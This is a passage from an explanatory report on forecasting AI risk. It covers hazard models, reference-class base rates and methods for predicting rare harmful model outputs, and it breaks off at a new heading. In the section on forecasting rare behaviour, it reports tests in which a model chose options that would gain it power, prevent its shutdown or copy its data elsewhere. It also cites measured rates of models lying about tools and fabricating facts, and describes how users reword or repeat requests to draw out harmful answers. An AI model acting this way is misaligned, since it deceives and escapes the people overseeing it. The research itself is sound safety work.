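Without safety research, slower progress raises the chance of catastrophe, because the state hazard accumulates for longer and the hazard from the steps stays the same. Suppose the state hazard is a constant 0.02 a month and the steps add 0.36 in total. If the advance takes 18 months, the state hazard contributes another 0.36, so the cumulative hazard is 0.72 and the chance of catastrophe is 51 percent. If it takes 36 months, the state hazard contributes 0.72, so the cumulative hazard is 1.08 and the chance is 66 percent.

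A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues because the existing models are still in use. Whether the pause reduces the total hazard depends on how much researchers learn in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, the cumulative hazard at full speed is 1.386. A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.018, because the first models are not very dangerous. Each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so a year of it reduces the 1.386 to 0.493. Adding the 0.018 from the pause gives a total of 0.511, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

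A pause just before the last milestone would be far more dangerous. The state hazard at that point is about 0.60 a month, so a one-month pause would carry a 44 percent chance of catastrophe even if safety research continued. There would also be almost no later hazard left to reduce, because under the model's assumptions the danger ends when AI reaches that milestone.

Safety research does not guarantee that slower development is safer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a counterexample in which the state hazard is the same at every capability level and there is no step hazard, so slowing down only lengthens exposure to the hazard. With the main scenario's numbers, however, extending development from 18 to 69 months reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent.

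### Assumed inputs

Such large effects depend on inputs that nobody has measured. The table lists the most important ones in Gan's scenario.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Duration at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance if regulators cap each company's risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
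| Share of the hazard that is state hazard | half | Gan's assumption |
| Share of the hazard in the upper half of the capability range | three quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of computing power | doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption, in line with a measured trend in AI training |
| Later hazard removed by a month of safety research | 8.3% | Gan's calculation from the 75% and 40% |

Gan says the numbers are a scenario, not estimates. Gan gets the 8.3 percent by treating the proposed regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power stops growing, and then finding the value that makes the chance of catastrophe 40 percent. The figure does not come from any study of safety research. The fall from 75 to 40 percent is therefore an input to the model, not evidence that a pause would work.

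The 75 percent is also higher than the 5 to 10 percent that the median AI researcher gave in surveys Gan cites. A 10 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105, about one thirteenth of Gan's.

The assumed timing of the danger matters just as much when forecasters try to learn from a period without a catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months, and the chance of getting through the first 15 months safely is 71 percent. A forecaster who applied the time-invariant rule after 15 safe months would put the chance of catastrophe in the last three at 3/18, or 17 percent, while the model puts it at 65 percent.

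The absence of past catastrophes would also make it hard to enforce a limit on the hazard. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. A company at the cap would have an 89 percent chance of a year without catastrophe, but one at five times the cap would still have a 55 percent chance. The assessors would therefore need other evidence to estimate the hazard.

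### What a hazard curve omits

A hazard curve adds all causes together. If failures of a shared model contribute 0.03 a year to the hazard of the illustrative crisis and fraud contributes 0.01, the curve shows 0.04. The curve would look the same if the two figures were swapped, but a bank or a government would prepare differently.

Rules that count years without an event also leave out warning signs. Four years without a billion-dollar loss give the same estimate whether the largest loss was $1 million or $990 million. A forecaster could raise the estimate after a near miss, but would have to guess by how much, because there are no past crises from which to work out how often near misses come before one.

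Earlier events can change the hazard too, and a curve drawn in advance averages over whether they happen. Suppose there is an even chance of a 500-million-dollar AI incident in 2027. If it happens, governments impose strict controls and the hazard of the illustrative crisis falls to 0.01 a year. If it doesn't, companies grow careless and the hazard rises to 0.07. A curve drawn at the end of 2026 would show about 0.04 for 2028, which would be too high if the incident happened and too low if it didn't.

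## Choosing past cases to supply a base rate

A count of quiet years uses only AI's own short record. A forecaster who wants more data can use the frequency of billion-dollar losses in other fields, such as cybercrime or nuclear power, as a base rate for the illustrative crisis. The arithmetic is easy, but the forecaster has to decide which fields are similar enough to AI.

### The outside view

Forecasters call this approach the outside view. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called it the external approach. They distinguished information about the case itself from information about how similar cases turned out. For a forecast of a new novel's sales, the first kind includes the author and the plot, and the second is how well novels usually sell. They thought that neglecting the second kind was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. A builder may correctly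 judge that a strike, a late delivery and bad weather are each unlikely, and still overlook the substantial chance that at least one will delay the work.

Their remedy starts with the average for the reference class and moves only part of the way towards the forecaster's impression of the case. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. The editor also expects to pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Since guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time, the 80 percent converts to a predictability score of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected forecast therefore moves 60 percent of the way from 4,000 to 12,000, which gives 8,800 copies. They warned that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure.

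The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg applied the idea to construction costs. His method, reference class forecasting, places a new project within the distribution of results from similar finished projects, without trying to predict what will go wrong. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. He also retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

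British transport planners began using reference class forecasting in 2004, according to the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, reports that Britain then beat its target for the probability of finishing within budget by 12 percent, while the United States, without the method, missed its target by 17 percent. The two countries differ in other ways too, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles, and most of the direct comparisons they describe favour the method over conventional estimates. One exception was Iceland, where the existing transport forecasts were already fairly accurate. Scholars still dispute whether overruns come mainly from optimism or from complexity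 and honest error, but the method can work in either case because it relies only on past outcomes.

This is good evidence for railways, where planners can consult measured overruns from many finished projects, but much weaker evidence for a crisis that has never happened. Flyvbjerg himself says that a suitable class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent.

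### Three classes for the illustrative crisis

The forecaster first lists the features of AI that could affect the chance of a billion-dollar loss. Criminals can exploit it, many firms depend on the same few systems, and it is a new technology whose dangers engineers are still discovering. Cyberattacks share the first feature, accidental software failures share the second, and the early decades of nuclear power share the third.

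Next, the forecaster counts the losses in each class and divides by the exposure, measured here in years. Common estimates put at least four cyberattacks between 2016 and 2025 above 1 billion dollars: the NotPetya malware of 2017, the attack on the payments company Change Healthcare in 2024, and the theft from the Bybit cryptocurrency exchange and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025. The clearest case of a software failure causing a loss that large in the same decade is the CrowdStrike update of 2024. For nuclear power, the count starts in 1954, when the station at Obninsk in the Soviet Union became the first to supply an electricity grid, and ends with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which cost about 1 billion dollars to clean up. These cases are well known and were not found by a systematic search, so the first two counts are probably too low.

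| Reference class | Losses above about 1 billion dollars | Years | Rate per year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 86% |
| Accidental software failures | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 39% |
| Early nuclear power | 1 | 25 | 0.04 | 18% |

The last column uses the Poisson formula. The nuclear rate happens to equal the working figure of 0.04 a year, but the match doesn't confirm that figure.

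Each row's estimate is also uncertain. With one event in ten years, the 90 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.005 to 0.47 a year, which means a five-year chance of 3 to 91 percent. The estimates also depend on how events are classified. Flight-control software contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and a forecaster who counted them together as one software failure would raise the middle row from 39 to 63 percent.

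The count in the nuclear row also stops at the first accident, and choosing a period that ends with an event tends to exaggerate the rate. Here the effect is small. Extending the count to 2025 adds Chernobyl and Fukushima, for a total of three accidents in about 71 years, or 0.042 a year. But people probably think of nuclear power in this context because of its famous accidents. Technologies that spread without a disaster come to mind less easily, and leaving them out makes the base rate too high.

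### Combining the answers

The simplest way to combine the three classes is to average their probabilities, which gives 48 percent. This suits a forecaster who thinks one of the classes is the right guide but cannot tell which.

The other common method averages the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 86 percent corresponds to odds of about 6.4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.85. The log-odds for the other two classes are −0.43 and −1.51. The average of the three is −0.03, which converts back to 49 percent.

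The two methods agree here because the high and low answers roughly balance. They would disagree if one class gave a probability close to zero. If the nuclear class had given 1 in 1,000 instead of 18 percent, the average probability would fall only to 42 percent, while averaging the log-odds would give 14 percent. On the log-odds scale, 1 percent and 0.1 percent are about as far apart as 50 and 9 percent, so one probability near zero has a large effect. If a class had no losses and the forecaster entered its rate as zero, the combined answer would also be zero. A forecaster who averages log-odds therefore needs to give such classes a small positive rate first, for example with the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule.

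Both ways of averaging treat the classes as alternative estimates of the same risk. If the classes instead describe separate routes to a crisis, and AI is as dangerous on each route as the older technology was, the forecaster should add the rates. The total is 0.54 crises a year, which gives a 93 percent chance of at least one in five years.

The last step is to adjust for known differences. The cyberattack row counts every kind of attack, but the illustrative crisis requires an AI system to have caused the harm. If AI causes one in five billion-dollar attacks between 2027 and 2031, that row's rate falls to 0.08 a year and its probability to 33 percent, and the average of the three probabilities falls from 48 to 30 percent. The one in five is a guess about AI, the kind of judgment the outside view was meant to reduce reliance on, and it affects the result far more than the choice between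 averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds. Kahneman and Tversky's correction would limit how far such guesses could move the forecast, but estimating its predictability score requires a record of crisis forecasts, which nobody has.

### Davidson's comparison classes

Davidson went through similar steps when he set the first-trial probability for his AGI forecast. He chose four reference classes because he could get a meaningful limit or estimate from each, not because they were the most relevant.

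| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or more aggressively 1/300 | weakly informative |
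| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he lowered his conservative estimate to allow for the fields that failed. That estimate, 1/300, implies a 25 percent chance of AGI within a century of sustained effort. For the limit in the second row, he assumed that two developments in history had an impact comparable to AGI's, though he admits that the true number may be zero.

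Davidson used the third class to check for absurd results. If scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and each had a high first-trial probability, several should arrive within a decade. He expected fewer than 0.5 to arrive in that time, so he capped the first-trial probability.

The class he trusted least, mathematical conjectures, has the best data. Records show fairly directly how often mathematicians solve an open conjecture in a given year, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. The most relevant class gives a range from 1/3000 to 1/50. Under his 2021 assumptions, that range implies a 0.5 to 12 percent chance of AGI by 2036. He combined the classes by judgment rather than with a formula and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He described all four arguments as fairly weak and noted that his reviewers had suggested other classes.

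### Sudden jumps in technology

A base rate can also address a narrower question about AI, such as whether its abilities will jump suddenly. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the past trend predicted. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

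The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and looked for jumps equal to at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate that clearly broke with the earlier trend. It found 14, spread over 12 of the trends and caused by ten events. Nuclear weapons gave a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. The group found no jump of even ten years in the study's two AI trends, which were the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the accuracy of image recognition at the time of the AlexNet program's advance in 2012.

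Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had a large jump somewhere in their record, and some records cover centuries. The average chance of a large jump was about 0.1 percent per year for each trend, or 0.5 percent over five years. A forecast about AI in the next five years needs the five-year figure. Even that is too high for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the group describes its results as a loose upper bound.

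The number of jumps also depends on the curve researchers use to define normal progress. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 has eleven jumps equal to 10 to 100 years of normal progress when compared with straight-line or exponential growth, but none when compared with a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential.

### Borrowing a loss distribution

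A forecaster can borrow more than a rate from another field. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes starting with the whole distribution of losses or delays from a similar, better-documented process, which he calls a lookalike distribution. His example is a warehouse where AI-driven robots take over from conventional machines. The delays of the old machines provide the starting curve F, and a second, heavy-tailed curve G represents rare failures peculiar to AI:

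F_AI(x) = (1 − ε) × F(x) + ε × G(x)

Here F(x) and G(x) are the chances that a loss is no larger than x, and ε is the small share of incidents that follow G. G could be a generalised Pareto distribution.

For the illustrative crisis, suppose there are 400 incidents a year and the borrowed curve puts one in 10,000 above 1 billion dollars. That gives the same 18 percent chance over five years as before. Now let a share ε of 1 percent of incidents follow a heavier curve G, which puts one in 50 above 1 billion. The overall fraction of incidents above 1 billion triples to about 3 in 10,000, and the five-year chance rises to 45 percent. Two thirds of the new rate comes from ε and G, which experts would have to choose by judgment.

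Perrier recommends refitting as data on AI accumulate. He also describes a simpler version, in which the forecaster starts by giving AI the same distribution as the system it replaces, then changes the curve if tests show a poor fit. This should work well for ordinary delays and much less well for disasters. In the example above, the second curve shifts the cumulative distribution by at most one percentage point, but a standard test on 400 incidents typically detects a poor fit only when the gap is about seven points. The paper demonstrates the approach on a simulated delivery business, so how well a lookalike predicts real AI losses remains unknown.

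### The reference class problem

All these methods face what philosophers now call the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn discussed in 1866. Every case belongs to many classes, the classes give different probabilities, and no general rule determines which class to use.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses a rodeo to illustrate the problem. Of the 1,000 people who attended, 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian and a former Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent if the reference class is the whole crowd, 10 percent if it is the Scouts and 33 percent if it is the Canadians.

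The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That rules out the whole crowd, but it doesn't settle the choice between Scouts and Canadians, because neither group contains the other, and the class of Canadian Scouts contains only Alfred. The illustrative crisis raises the same problem. AI shares some features with cyberattacks and others with nuclear power, and the class of technologies that share all its features contains only AI. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem also affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies.

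Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. If two models of hospital readmissions disagree about a large group of patients, the hospital can check what happened to that group, then improve whichever model was wrong, or both. Two equally well-supported models therefore can't go on disagreeing about a large share of the patients. This could help someone who forecasts thousands of small AI incidents, but the illustrative crisis has no such group to check.

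### If AI is unlike every class

Forecasters usually deal with the reference class problem for a single case by using several classes, weighting them by relevance and reporting the spread. This is sensible when some class is roughly right, but it helps much less if AI differs from all of them in the same way.

Suppose AI's ability to make its own plans, which malware, faulty updates and reactors lacked, triples the rate of billion-dollar losses. The three answers would then be nearly 100, 78 and 45 percent, and their average would be 74 percent instead of 48. Adding a fourth or fifth older technology would not reveal the error, because those technologies could not make plans either.

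Weighting the classes has a related limit. A forecaster who puts 80 percent of the weight on nuclear power and 10 percent on each of the others gets 27 percent, but no set of weights can bring the average probability below 18 or above 86 percent. The critic argues that the true answer may lie outside that range. The range shows how much the classes disagree, but we can't assign a probability that it contains the true answer.

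The forecaster could reserve some weight for the possibility that no class of past cases applies. If that weight is a fifth, the combined forecast ranges from 39 to 57 percent as the assumed chance of a crisis in that case rises from 5 to 95 percent. This range shows how much the doubt affects the forecast, but the forecaster needs some basis other than past cases for the 5 and 95 percent figures.

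The claim that AI is unique is not enough to dismiss a base rate. Kahneman and Tversky observed that people who know a case in detail, or are deeply involved in it, tend to see it as unique and overlook relevant statistics. A critic of the base rate should therefore say which difference matters and whether it makes a crisis more or less likely. Autonomy might raise the rate, while the ability to correct a faulty model everywhere within hours might lower it. But Kahneman and Tversky also accepted that some problems are essentially unique, such as predicting when researchers would find an effective cure for leukemia, and thought that experts had to judge those from the case itself. For the illustrative crisis, the three classes give good reason to doubt that a billion-dollar loss is nearly impossible, but they can't settle whether its probability is 20 or 80 percent.

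### What a base rate leaves out

A base rate leaves out every feature of the case that did not define the class. The nuclear row accounts for AI being a hazardous new technology, but not for the fact that anyone can copy some models for free, whereas a reactor needs a site, fuel and usually a licence. Two forecasters could disagree completely about how well AI companies test their models and still get 18 percent from that row. The figure would also stay the same if those companies halved their failure rate in 2027 or gave their models control of bank accounts, because it depends only on what happened at nuclear power stations between 1954 and 1979.

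## Forecasting rare model behaviour from test queries to full deployment

Developers can test an AI model directly, which gives them evidence about the system itself that a base rate from older technologies doesn't include. The event question here is whether a released model will ever produce a particular harmful behaviour, such as telling a user how to make a dangerous substance. Developers usually test for this with hundreds or thousands of queries, but users send language models billions of queries a day.

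### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model produces the behaviour once in every million queries on average. The chance of at least one case in a million queries is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 0.63

or 63 percent. A test of 1,000 queries would find nothing 99.9 percent of the time.

A test that finds no cases of a behaviour makes a high rate unlikely. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 queries would find at least one case 95 percent of the time. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same rule to samples of 100,000 conversations, which would probably reveal any behaviour with a rate above 3 in 100,000. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, a developer would need about 3 million answers with no cases. Even then, a model answering a billion queries a day could still produce almost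 1,000 cases daily.

### Elicitation probability

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that a model refuses in a test might get a harmful answer if it is sent again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), by a team based mostly at Anthropic, defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows a given behaviour. If three out of 10,000 answers to a query are harmful, the estimate is 0.0003.

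Models have a small chance of complying with many of the requests they usually refuse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but 74 percent got at least one harmful answer when the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

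An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many answers even rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself produce a figure of 63 percent. Olmo's figure was 17.9 percent, so the judge probably raised at most about one false alarm per 50,000 answers to an average request.

Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 1,000 queries means generating 10 million answers. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample from that, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10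 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Jones and colleagues mostly used a substitute that takes a single calculation per query, the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful sentence.

### Extending the line

The Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues uses the riskiest test queries to forecast the riskiest queries in deployment. It begins by converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

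ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier query. The forecaster keeps the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. With m test queries, the share of all queries that score at least as high as the i-th highest is about i/(m + 1). The forecaster then fits a straight line to the ten points:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a is negative because high scores are rarer. In a deployment of n queries, the riskiest one should have a score that about one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

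ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, the tenth riskiest has 10⁻⁶, and the line passes through both. One query in 100 is at least as risky as the tenth, and one in 1,000 is as risky as the first. So when queries become ten times rarer, the size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, which is division by 1.5. On a straight line, every further tenfold step divides it by 1.5 again.

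| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the generalised Pareto distribution. The highest values from many distributions tend towards one of three patterns. The Gumbel pattern has an exponential tail, equivalent to a shape ξ of zero. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy with how smoothly language models improve as training grows. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mainly on how well it forecasts.

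### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold, such as 50 percent. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

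1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

Only aggregate risk answers the event question. It can be high even when no single query is likely to elicit the behaviour. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the aggregate risk is 63 percent, even though the worst-query risk is only one in a million and no query exceeds the 50 percent threshold. In the worked example above, the aggregate risk over a million queries is about 74 percent, although only one query in 2.4 billion would elicit the behaviour more often than not.

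### Results on the models of 2024

For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

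The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
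| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety decision. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28 percent were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger evaluation sets reduced the error. For deployments of 10,000 queries, it fell from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000.

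Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34 percent of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72 percent of the time.

The misaligned choices in the table come from a second experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would give it more power, prevent its shutdown or copy its data elsewhere. Jones and colleagues used 100,000 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play, such as sales or medical assistant. The figures pool all three kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how well the method forecast power-seeking alone.

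The small errors of 0.06 and 0.12 include easy cases, in which some test prompt had already made the misaligned option more likely than not. Without those cases, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average, a modest improvement on the baseline's 0.18. A model's answers to invented multiple-choice questions may also be weak evidence of what it would do with real tools.

### Changing users and missing tails

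Both experiments drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, but real users can adapt, for example by rewording a request after a refusal. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so someone looking for a wording that works will probably find riskier queries than a random sample would contain. Users can also repeat a query. If its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

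The method can fail even if users behave as they did in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they split 2,300 prompts at random into 250 for the test and 2,050 for the deployment, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

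Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources. First, chance affects the ten highest scores, and the usual estimate of their rarity makes the line slightly too steep, which tends to push forecasts up. That may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Second, the true tail may curve away from the line, and if it is heavier than exponential, the forecast is too low. Third, a kind of query may be too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. If one prompt in 100 million triggers a failure, a test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion would contain about a hundred. Ordinary AI incidents hide shared-model failures in much the same way.

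A better curve cannot solve this last problem if common queries carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model so that its riskiest queries fall closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, this typically cut the squared error by a factor of 3.3. The training presumably corrects only for kinds of query the developer already has, so a new kind could still make the forecast badly wrong.

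### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has tested a different forecasting method, which involves no extrapolation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. They used an automated grader to count how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These rates were the forecasts, which the team compared with the rates in real conversations after release.

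OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, though the team revised them after the model's release but before looking at the results. The table shows five of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, chosen to include good and bad ones, in cases per 100,000 replies.

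| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Support for extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, and repeating GPT-5.2's rate would have been much closer. Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that rates would not change. It had seemed slightly better until the team found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The simulation was more useful for the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating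 the no-change forecast on eight of them.

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model to separate the effects of new conversations from those of an unrealistic simulation. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary users did not change their behaviour much between these two models, but it doesn't cover models with new abilities or people who set out to misuse a model.

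Older conversations give a harder test of whether past queries resemble future ones. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise for five OpenAI models with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Ninety-five percent of the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of the real ones. But for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to using tools and carrying out long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little of the activity in which those failures occur.

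None of these comparisons tests the Gumbel-tail method on a full deployment. Williams and colleagues studied behaviours common enough to count, and OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times a day. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gives the same difficulty measuring rare behaviours as a reason to estimate tails separately. Jones and colleagues never forecast beyond 500,000 queries, so forecasting for billions would extend their line by several more orders of magnitude.

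Simulations of models working as agents are smaller still. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That result is useful for comparing the two models, but a behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still have a true rate as high as 1 in 18,000.

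### From a harmful answer to actual harm

An elicitation forecast counts every harmful answer equally, whether it went to a student testing the model's limits or a criminal with a laboratory, and whether or not it was correct or anyone acted on it. To forecast the illustrative crisis, the forecaster also needs the chance that a harmful answer leads to a billion-dollar loss. If a model gave a million harmful answers a year and one in 25 million led to such a loss, the rate would be 0.04 crises a year. Sampling the model more often would improve the estimate of how many harmful answers it gives but provide no information about the chance that one leads to such a loss.

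The formula for aggregate risk also assumes that answers are independent once the elicitation probabilities are known. This is reasonable for unrelated users in separate chats, but much less so for many copies of one model that work together, read the same files and respond to each other's messages.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a harmful action. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent, and more than five failures would be very unlikely. If instead they all read the same web page, and one page in 1,000 makes every copy fail, the chance of any failure is only 0.1 percent, but when it happens all 1,000 copies fail at once. The average number of failures is one in both cases, and a developer who tested the copies one at a time, each on a different page, would measure the same failure rate in both.

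## Forecasting trends on the supposition that a scenario holds

A forecaster can suppose that a scenario holds and forecast an aggregate within it, rather than predict whether a particular event will occur. The aggregate might be the number of AI incidents, economic output, employment or the arrival date of a technology. No developer can sample queries from an economy in which AI systems run most companies, because no such economy exists, but a forecaster can still ask what would follow if it did.

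The AI testing organization METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs panels of experts and forecasters, conducted a pilot survey about hypothetical situations involving AI that speeds up its own development. Eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) predicted how much progress would accelerate and how society would change in each situation.

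### Averaging over scenarios

The law of total probability combines conditional forecasts into an overall one. If the scenarios S₁, S₂ and so on cover every possibility, and no two can hold at once, the chance of an event Y is

P(Y) = P(S₁) × P(Y | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(Y | S₂) + …

Here P(Y | S₁) is the chance of Y given that S₁ holds. Expected counts combine the same way. The table uses invented numbers for three scenarios about how widely people use AI by 2030.

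| Scenario | Probability | Expected AI incidents in 2030 | Chance of the illustrative crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use spreads slowly | 50% | 400 | 4% |
| Use spreads steadily | 30% | 1,000 | 10% |
| Use spreads rapidly | 20% | 6,000 | 65% |
| Overall | 100% | 1,700 | 18% |

None of the scenarios has close to 1,700 incidents or an 18 percent chance of a crisis. An agency that hired for 1,700 incidents would have far too many staff in the first two scenarios and less than a third of the staff it needed in the last. The 18 percent is still the right figure for a bet on the crisis, but 13 of those 18 percentage points come from a scenario that probably won't happen. A forecaster who learned in 2029 that AI use was spreading slowly should cut the estimate to 4 percent or less.

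### A median year of 2050

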